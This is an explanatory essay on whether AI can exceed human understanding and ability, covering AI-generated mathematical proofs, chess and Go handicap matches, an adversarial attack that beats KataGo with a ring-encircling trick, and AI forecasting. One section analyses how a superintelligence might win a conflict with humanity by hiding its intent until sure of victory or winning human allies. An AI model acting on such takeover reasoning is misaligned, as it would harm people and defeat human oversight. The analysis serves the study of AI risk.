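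The grandmasters also learned without an explanation. The method doesn't describe concepts in words, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may miss much of the concepts' depth. Better explanations might have raised the scores further. But some of AlphaZero's strength comes from how much it calculates, and a person can't learn that from a lesson. A player can follow every move of a queen sacrifice and still be unable to find the next one during a game.

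### Finding a proof and checking it

Mathematics separates these two abilities more cleanly than chess does. If a proof has 30 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, there are $10^{30}$ possible sequences to search, but someone given the right one has only 30 steps to check. A good mathematician may need to consider only a few moves at each step, but checking a proof is usually still far easier than finding it.

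Mathematicians don't know how much harder finding a solution must be than checking one. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Genewein and colleagues list this among "candidate refutations". If the disproof holds, finding solutions is easier than most experts thought, but it could still be much harder than checking them.

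A computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. The most popular is Lean, in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. Writing proofs this way was "excruciatingly tedious" until recently, according to Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, but AI systems now do most of it. If Lean accepts a proof and the checking program has no relevant bug, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or whether anybody trusts them.

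The guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean. In Lean's main library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, so $1/0 = 0$ is a theorem. Mathematicians chose this convention for convenience, but a reader who didn't know it would misunderstand the result. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which takes expertise but usually much less time than reading the proof.

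### Ten thousand agents and one vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had answered it.

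OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found a proof. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution and passed useful ideas between groups. One group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it.

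The central idea is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. Its fast core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. The proof covers a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth outside force acting on it, which is one of the cases the prize rules accept.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the proof. Reading them at 300 tokens a minute would take a person about 3,600 years of full-time work, but nobody has to, because only the final proof needs to be right. The amount of work also doesn't show that people could never have found the result. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already seen how to use the outside force to break the equations. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with help from Anthropic's models, used this approach to show that the equations for frictionless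 fluids can break down. They later accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

An independent team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge has since found that the Lean proof and the written paper do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code is probably still a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, requires at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians before it considers a solution, according to TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem*.

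### 722 manuscripts

A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They withdrew the claim when it turned out that the model had only found published solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

The claims of October 2026 are much larger and so far look much more solid. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. It had given its model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give a success rate, because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results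 it considered significant. It has not published the problems that the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem are hard for the model.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, found answers to 16 problems he had worked on for years. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that he wept so loudly he woke his daughter.

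OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those are a small share of the 722 papers, but readers had hardly begun reading them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof.

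Many of the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was also rude about some of the texts, although another mathematician thought the ones he had seen cited earlier work better than others did.

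A specialist who can't follow a paper can't tell from that alone whether the idea is beyond him or the paper is badly written. The October papers are uneven, which suggests that bad writing explains at least some of the difficulty, and OpenAI has promised better explanations. No one has yet pointed to a result in the collection that remained incomprehensible after a serious attempt to explain it.

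### Accepted but not understood

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, rests on firm foundations, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, with a Lean version of about a million lines. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess it, and they accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

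They had a good reason to accept the proof anyway, because the Lean check does not depend on their understanding. But the check shows only that the theorem is true, which physicists already believed. They would have learned mainly from the reasons it is true. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so experts have a starting point for understanding it. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban could have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the result fails the new-tasks test, even though no human completed it.

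The most extreme case came ten days later. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. Other mathematicians ran the code through several proof-checkers, which all accepted it. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take one person more than 23 years of full-time work. Nobody can yet say whether it contains new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. (Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.)

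Even before AI, mathematicians produced proofs that probably no single person has checked in full. One is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, which took about a hundred mathematicians and tens of thousands of journal pages. But people wrote every part of that proof and could explain their own part to others. The Riemann code has no such authors, although anyone can question the model that helped produce it.

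### Whether people can catch up

Optimists can point out that people have always understood far more than they could have discovered. Teenagers learn calculus, though hardly any of them could have invented it. The grandmasters seem to have learned from AlphaZero, and the vortex makes sense to people who could never have found it. Long proofs also tend to get shorter as mathematicians find better concepts, and AI systems could help find those concepts. On this view, the gap between people and machines is not a difference in kind under the understanding test, because people could understand the unread proofs and just haven't worked through them yet.

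This can't work for every theorem. Suppose a formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement. A computer could then check whether a statement has a proof by trying every text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements, so no such formula exists. Even a limit of a billion pages for each word of the statement would be too low for some theorems. Nobody could read even the shortest proofs of these theorems, however well they were explained, unless mathematicians adopted stronger axioms that allowed shorter ones. But nobody knows whether any theorem that mathematicians care about is like this.

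The growth in output is a more immediate worry. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Buckmaster and Alpöge put the computing cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof at about $15 million. If both figures are right and the trend lasts ten years, a similar run would then cost about $14. The number of people able to read the results will not grow nearly as fast. If mathematicians can properly understand half of this year's machine-made results, and output doubles annually while their reading speed stays the same, they will understand one result in 64 five years later. If AI explanations double their reading speed every year, the share stays at a half.

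Each result might be clear to anyone who found time for it, even if there are too few readers for all of them. But mathematics is cumulative. If machines build new theorems on thousands of their own earlier ones, using concepts they also introduced, a person may have to learn all the rest before understanding the latest theorem. At some point this would take longer than a career. The later results would then pass the understanding test against any single person, even if no step in the chain were difficult.

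So far the evidence favours the optimists on individual ideas and the pessimists on volume. The Riemann proof should provide a better test than anything in chess, because it did not have to pass a teachability filter. If mathematicians can explain its main ideas to graduate students in a few years, its length of 17 million lines will have been a poor measure of how hard it was to understand. If the best experts, with the best AI tutors, still have only a shorter program that Lean accepts, that will be much stronger evidence of a gap that explanation cannot close.

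## Chess and Go against a stronger player with fewer pieces

Chess players have long arranged contests that resemble the outcome test. When two players differ greatly in skill, the stronger one gives odds by starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The results show how much missing material greater skill can make up for.

### What a rating gap predicts

The Elo system rates players by their results. A beginner may have a few hundred points and a master about 2,200, while Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2,882. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

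$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 24% |
| 700 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 2,400 | 99.9999% | 1 point in a million games |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A score of 76% over 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

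The figure for 2,400 points is an extrapolation, because nobody plays a million games against an opponent that far above them. The formula also assumes that both sides start with all their pieces. Nobody fitted it to handicap games, so it can't predict how a missing rook will affect the result.

### Results with missing pieces

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes a casual player's games against Stockfish 14, a program rated 3,549. The player was titotal, whose own rating was about 1,100. With equal pieces, the formula gives such a player one point in about 1.3 million games.

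The other results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It lost its first big match at knight odds in March 2024, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Its volunteers then made a network for such games, tuning it on knight-odds games between the older version and a program that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

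Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the handicap programs on his home computers. He reported their matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The later results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Contest | Program plays without | Human's time | Program's result |
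|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish v titotal | Queen | – | 1 win, 9 losses |
| Stockfish v titotal | Two bishops | – | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Stockfish v titotal | Rook | – | About 50 games, all won except 1 draw and 1 loss |
| Leela v David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz | Lost 3–7 |
| Leela v Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Leela v Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
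| Leela v Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Leela v Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| Leela v Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 minutes | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Leela v top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Leela v club field in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
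| Leela v Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes | Lost 14–20 |

The times are for a whole game, and in most games the human also got extra seconds for each move. Games of about three to five minutes are called blitz, and those of an hour or more are called classical.

titotal beat Stockfish at queen odds with a simple plan, which was to avoid bad blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The human therefore started with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had traded off their bishops and knights, it was 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with.

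A rook is worth one point less than two bishops, but titotal found a missing rook far harder to exploit. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so the amateur had almost no material advantage in the opening, and the extra rook was little help if the game was decided before it came into play.

Extra material is also worth more to players who know how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker side is near international master level, one title below grandmaster. Kaufman puts the value at perhaps 600 points when the weaker side is rated 1,800, and 50 between average eight-year-olds, who soon lose the extra knight. This explains how titotal's father, playing without a queen, could beat titotal as a young child, while Stockfish, with the same handicap, couldn't beat titotal as an adult.

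Leela's results are much stronger. The Elo formula can be used in reverse to convert a score into a performance rating. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, the expected score for a player rated 155 points above the field. The field's average rating was 2,166, so Leela performed at 2,321, although it was running up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Many of its opponents were teenagers and probably stronger than their ratings. Against the top-50 grandmasters in blitz, whose ratings averaged 2,714, the same calculation gives Leela a performance rating of 2,909.

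Knight odds in blitz pass the outcome test. According to Kaufman, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 such games against Leela before Nakamura's match, with no wins. Rook odds don't clearly pass, since Leela won about two-thirds of its rook-odds games against the same class of player.

For the queen-for-knight challenge, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row. After 300 games at the fastest speed, Leela had scored over 86%, so he allowed the humans an extra second per move. Even then, only Xiong scored above 50%. International master Felix Xie came next with 25–32. Xiong lost more than he won on his first day, and said earlier practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped him.

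Most of this evidence comes from people who work on Leela, although the games are public. Casual games on the chess site Lichess are less reliable evidence than the matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of those games, suggests that they may overstate the program's strength. Players who start to win tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while losers keep trying, and many people copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual.

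### Playing for human mistakes

Leela does better than Stockfish at these games mainly because it makes different assumptions about its opponent. An ordinary engine searches for the move that does best against the best possible reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so the search does not favor positions in which a person might go wrong.

Suppose a quiet move gives the program a 5% chance of winning whatever the human does, and another move sets a trap that loses to one reply and wins against every other. An engine that calculates against the best reply gives the trap a 0% chance of winning and plays the quiet move. But if people miss that reply 30% of the time, the trap wins six times as often as the quiet move.

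Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, shows how large this effect can be. AlphaZero-style programs explore possible continuations again and again, and spend most of their effort on the moves that look best for whoever is to play. The longer they search, the more they expect the opponent to find the right reply. Joshi's method stops this at a chosen point. It fixes the proportions in which the opponent is expected to choose each reply, including the bad ones, and continues to improve only the program's own moves. He tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

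| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Giving the program more computation eventually made it play worse with ordinary search, but kept improving its play with Joshi's method. With that method, the handicap programs gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

Ordinary networks also misjudged positions where pieces were missing from the start, because they had learned from games that began with all of them. When the bishops were gone, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence", according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). The special network corrected both faults at once, so its success doesn't show how much each one mattered. Joshi's comparison suggests that the assumption about the opponent was a large part of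 the problem.

Some of the improvement would work against any opponent. Kaufman argues that a side with less material should always avoid even trades if it can, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Titotal's plan applies the same reasoning to the side with more material.

titotal's experiment therefore measured Stockfish's skill at an unfamiliar task, and said little about how much a player of that strength could achieve without a queen. By late 2025 a person needed to be close to international master level to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. Anyone who had treated the Stockfish games as a safe estimate of how much material is enough would have been badly wrong. The same mistake is possible with any estimate based on a system that was not trained for the contest in question.

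Even so, Leela cannot win from a theoretically lost position unless the human makes mistakes. In Jerusalem it needed surprisingly few. Nobody won at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela typically reduced its deficit gradually until one serious error by the human made the game close. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing it to playing while tired, but says the wins don't feel difficult. Players can usually see afterwards what they missed, so this gap does not pass the understanding test.

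### More time to think

Leela's performance at rook odds was almost 600 points lower in classical games than in blitz, although the human opponents were different. According to Leela Chess Zero, the quality of play usually differs by about 500 points between the two speeds. Most of Leela's wins in Jerusalem came from tactics that a master can find with enough time.

The extra time also went only to the humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that the program would move almost instantly because it could search only a limited number of positions, while Benjamin had an hour plus 30 seconds a move. Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, won the first two games by steering for blocked positions with symmetrical pawns, which computers have long played poorly. Kaufman guesses that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make knight odds about even for Nakamura,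 who lost 13 of 16 games at the faster speed.

In the queen-for-knight challenge, one extra second a move lowered Leela's performance by over 100 points, though by then many of the players had also had practice. The players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so the extra second added over a minute to a three-minute game.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz proves very little because players so easily overlook things at that speed. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Kaufman accepts that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but he replies that titled players seldom play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. Whittington is right that the blitz results can't be carried over to slow play, but they are some evidence about contests in which people have to decide quickly.

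None of these matches shows what would happen if both sides had more time. Joshi's results suggest that a longer search would make Leela stronger, so a slow game would help the human less if the program could also use the extra time.

### The ceiling of chess

In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the right replies can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess seems to have a similar limit, though a much higher one, and the best programs are probably close to it. Nobody has solved chess, but the vast majority of games between engines are drawn, as are most correspondence games in which players may use computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*.

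Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, compares the April 2026 final of an engine championship, which ended 59–41, with earlier finals in which the loser scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to rating gaps of only 14 to 63 points.

Vinding uses the ceiling on chess skill to argue against the picture in which the village idiot and Einstein stand side by side. He cites estimates that perfect play would have a rating of about 3,600, only some 700 points above the best human. The gap between a human beginner and the champion is about 2,500 points, so the human range in chess is much wider than the remaining distance to perfection.

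In January 2025 VnExpress put the top engines above 3,600. Either the estimate for perfect play was too low or the figures aren't comparable, since engines are rated mostly on games against each other. This hardly affects Vinding's comparison, because the upper span would be as long as the lower one only if perfect play were rated nearly 5,400.

More seriously, Elo points measure results, not how much a player knows. Suppose a program draws nine games out of ten with a perfect player and loses the tenth. Its score of 45% puts it only 35 points below the perfect player. It could misjudge a huge number of positions and keep that rating, as long as those positions rarely decided a game. When most games are drawn, a much more skilled player can be rated only slightly higher.

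Handicap games reveal some of the skill that draws hide. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, handicap play improved by hundreds of Elo points in about a year, while engines were drawing most of their games from the normal starting position. The post itself predicts further progress from deeper search and from programs that study a particular opponent's habits, though its guess is that the room for improvement is moderate. The same game can have a low ceiling from one starting position and a much higher one from another, so finding a ceiling on a related task isn't enough to show that more intelligence would bring little advantage in a conflict.

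### A ring of stones in Go

Go players even out a difference in strength by letting the weaker player place extra stones before the game starts. In January 2018 Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, took two extra stones against the Chinese program Fine Art and still lost. As in chess, the strongest programs could give a world-class professional a head start and win.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, then described a way to beat one of these programs. The researchers trained an attacking program solely to defeat KataGo, a leading open-source engine. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not especially good at Go by ordinary standards.

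The attack works roughly like this:

1. The attacker makes a small group of stones inside territory that KataGo is likely to surround.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones form a closed ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside while also playing elsewhere on the board.
4. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses all the stones in it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating about 460 points above KataGo's, although KataGo would easily beat him in a normal game. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones, a head start with which a professional would expect to beat anyone.

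The weakness has been hard to remove. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: KataGo's own extra training on positions like those in the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. The defences helped against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of these attackers used variations on the ring.

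This is an example of the strange intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. It also shows that a single rating can't always predict who will win. An earlier attacking program beat KataGo when KataGo ran at weaker settings, but lost to human amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily, so no set of Elo ratings can predict all three results.

However, the human victory depended on unusual advantages. The researchers had a copy of KataGo that never changed, and their attacking program could practise against it for millions of games. The program found the trick, and a person then learned it. People might have the same access to an AI system they had built, but they would have to look for its weaknesses before a conflict began. An AI system can also search for human weaknesses, as Leela's handicap network learned to exploit human blind spots in much the same way.

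### From the board to the world

titotal's experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity facing an artificial general intelligence to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing the details of a game one could not expect to win. titotal answers that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. Leela has shown that the imbalance may have to be larger than it first appears, but the principle is sound. In chess the rules guarantee it, because a lone king can never give checkmate.

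The world offers many more possible moves than a chessboard, which could make skill more valuable. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after several attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. Near the end, Leela had so few possible moves that the commenter could check every one for danger. The commenter expected to lose if Leela instead started without a queen and one knight. Both handicaps remove 12 points of material, but the second leaves Leela with two more pieces and more ways to set traps. This is one player's guess, though it fits titotal's experience with trades. Outside chess, an opponent could also invent new kinds of pieces, such as weapons or software that nobody had prepared for.

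But more options help only a player who can tell which are good. A chess program has the exact rules and can test a plan in minutes. According to Joshi, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to surpass the version of Stockfish it faced. If each practice run of a real conflict took one day, the same number would take about 120,000 years. Simulations are faster, but only as good as their model of the world. Leela's trainers could use programs that imitate human chess players because people have left records of so many games. There are many records of how people behave in general, but none of how they respond to a hostile superintelligence.

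Hidden information could favour either side. titotal thinks it helps the more intelligent party, because it makes deception possible. Several readers add that a superintelligence would not reveal a conflict until it was sure of winning. In chess, by contrast, both players know when the game has started and can see which pieces the stronger side is missing. But intelligence can't always make up for missing information, so a better plan can still fail through bad luck. A player with a 60% chance in each contest has about a 97% chance of winning most of 100 contests, but an attempt to seize power might be a single contest, where the chance is still 60%.

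Adding other players also has mixed effects. Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides, and Pizarro and Cortés depended on allies who did. A persuasive AI might gain some of humanity's extra material the same way. But other people, companies and governments could unite against it. titotal points out that they would start with the world's armies and control over the electricity and computers the AI needed.

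People facing a more intelligent AI might also have other AI systems on their side. Kaufman refused to pay the prize to anyone suspected of using a chess engine, because a human with Stockfish's help and an extra queen would almost never lose. Outside chess, nobody would call this cheating. As titotal suggests, a weaker AI cooperating with people might help them defeat a much more intelligent one. This would work only if the weaker system was really on their side and good enough at the particular contest to help them use their other advantages.

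## Forecasting and persuasion

The best chess programs play far better than any human. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that few real tasks are like chess. They think machines win at chess because they are fast, and that most work doesn't need such speed. They also argue that at many other tasks, chance causes errors that nobody can avoid, and trained people already make few errors beyond those.

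"AI as Normal Technology" proposes two tasks as a test. It predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", especially if the humans work in teams and have "simple automated tools". It makes the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". If these predictions are right, a mind far more intelligent than any person could have almost no advantage at either task, and the gap there would remain one of degree.

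Parts of the prediction are vague. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that this is true almost by definition, since any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. The prediction is worth testing only if the "simple" tools exclude the AI that people are competing against.

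### Chaos and missing data

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. For an event with a true chance $p$ and a forecast $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

Skill can reduce the second part to zero, but the first is the same for everyone. On tosses of a fair coin it is 0.25, and no forecaster can do better on average. However, the "true chance" depends on what anyone can find out. A camera that measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might make the result almost certain.

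In a chaotic system, better measurement helps much less than one would expect, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast starts at $\varepsilon$ and doubles every $\tau$ days, the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit $\Delta$, which takes

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

days. With a doubling time of two days, instruments that are ten times as precise add $2\log_2 10$, or about 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6. A million times the precision adds 40 days, and an extra year would take a factor of about $10^{55}$. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model of the atmosphere, but even a perfect model would run into this limit.

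Some features of a chaotic system can be predicted far ahead. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Politics probably also has some features that can be predicted far ahead and others that can't. Barak and Edelman rely on chaos when they argue that planning far ahead brings little benefit, but nobody has measured how fast errors in political forecasts double, so the limit on useful forecasts could be weeks or decades.

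*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes a limit unrelated to chaos. Some problems don't shrink with more data, because part of the data is always missing. Recent US election polls, for example, commonly get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. Suppose 2% answer, and 52% of those favour one candidate. Without any assumption about the other 98%, her true support could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Making ten times as many calls at the same response rate would not narrow that range.

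An assumption can narrow the range. If the people who didn't answer differ from those who did by at most three points, her support is between 49% and 55%, which still isn't enough to predict the winner. A stronger assumption would narrow the range further, but fewer people would have reason to believe it. Medicine has the same problem, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the drug she didn't take. Randomised trials help, but some patients drop out or skip their doses.

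Dominitz and Manski see no sign that today's kind of AI will handle such problems better than people do. They are right that intelligence can't extract an answer that the evidence doesn't contain. But they also point out that a different type of data can solve the problem, as when tax records reveal the incomes of people who ignored a survey. A more intelligent mind might be much better at thinking of such data, so the limit applies only to a fixed body of evidence.

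### How much room remains

For Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to hold, the ceiling must not only exist but also lie close to what trained people can already do. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects rapid progress in AI, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. In 1980 the best forecasters seemed to be professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, and teams of superforecasters later did even better. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the current best for the limit.

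This history is a good reason to doubt that people have reached the ceiling, but it doesn't show how far away the ceiling is. Sprinters also keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins. AI Futures Project concedes that the room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much".

A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others suggests that there is little room to improve on simple forecasts. Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports games and 6% on box-office takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat it by 0.04. Reeves and his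 colleagues had anticipated part of this reply by looking separately at games between good and bad teams, where the markets' advantage was also small.

The essay then estimates the limit by analogy with three earlier advances, including the progress of chess programs since they overtook people. On a scale where professional superforecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100, the three analogies give limits of 56, 65 and 85. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, forecasters at those limits would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%.

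An average gain of four points can conceal a valuable skill. Suppose a forecaster could sort events priced at 50% into two equal groups, one with a real chance of 64% and the other with 36%. She would also give the events that happen an average of about 54%, but bets on the outcomes she favoured would win 64% of the time. The estimates are very rough, and Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that some of the scores behind them are guesses. They suggest that the ceiling on forecasting skill is above the best humans, but not so far above that AI would seem able to see the future.

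### AI against superforecasters

Claims that AI has caught up with people at forecasting have often come from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, argues that backtests are unreliable because information about the result can leak into what the system reads. In one backtest on 177 questions, a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better, but the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the model's probabilities and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

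The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores systems on questions as they are resolved. It generates its dataset questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Its market questions come from forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events.

Earlier in 2026, people still had a clear lead on the market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported a Brier score of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, described the AI's error rate as about 50% larger, but the Brier score squares each error, so the AI's typical miss was only about 23% larger.

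That lead then disappeared, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On all questions together, the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p ≈ 0.15 for each).

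Failing to find a difference between two forecasters doesn't prove that they are equally good. The Forecasting Research Institute last polled superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It says the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table, but these questions favour whoever can look up the most data.

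Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some market questions are not much different. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases help greatly with the first, and climate records with the second. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its examples are fair, and neither question is about geopolitics.

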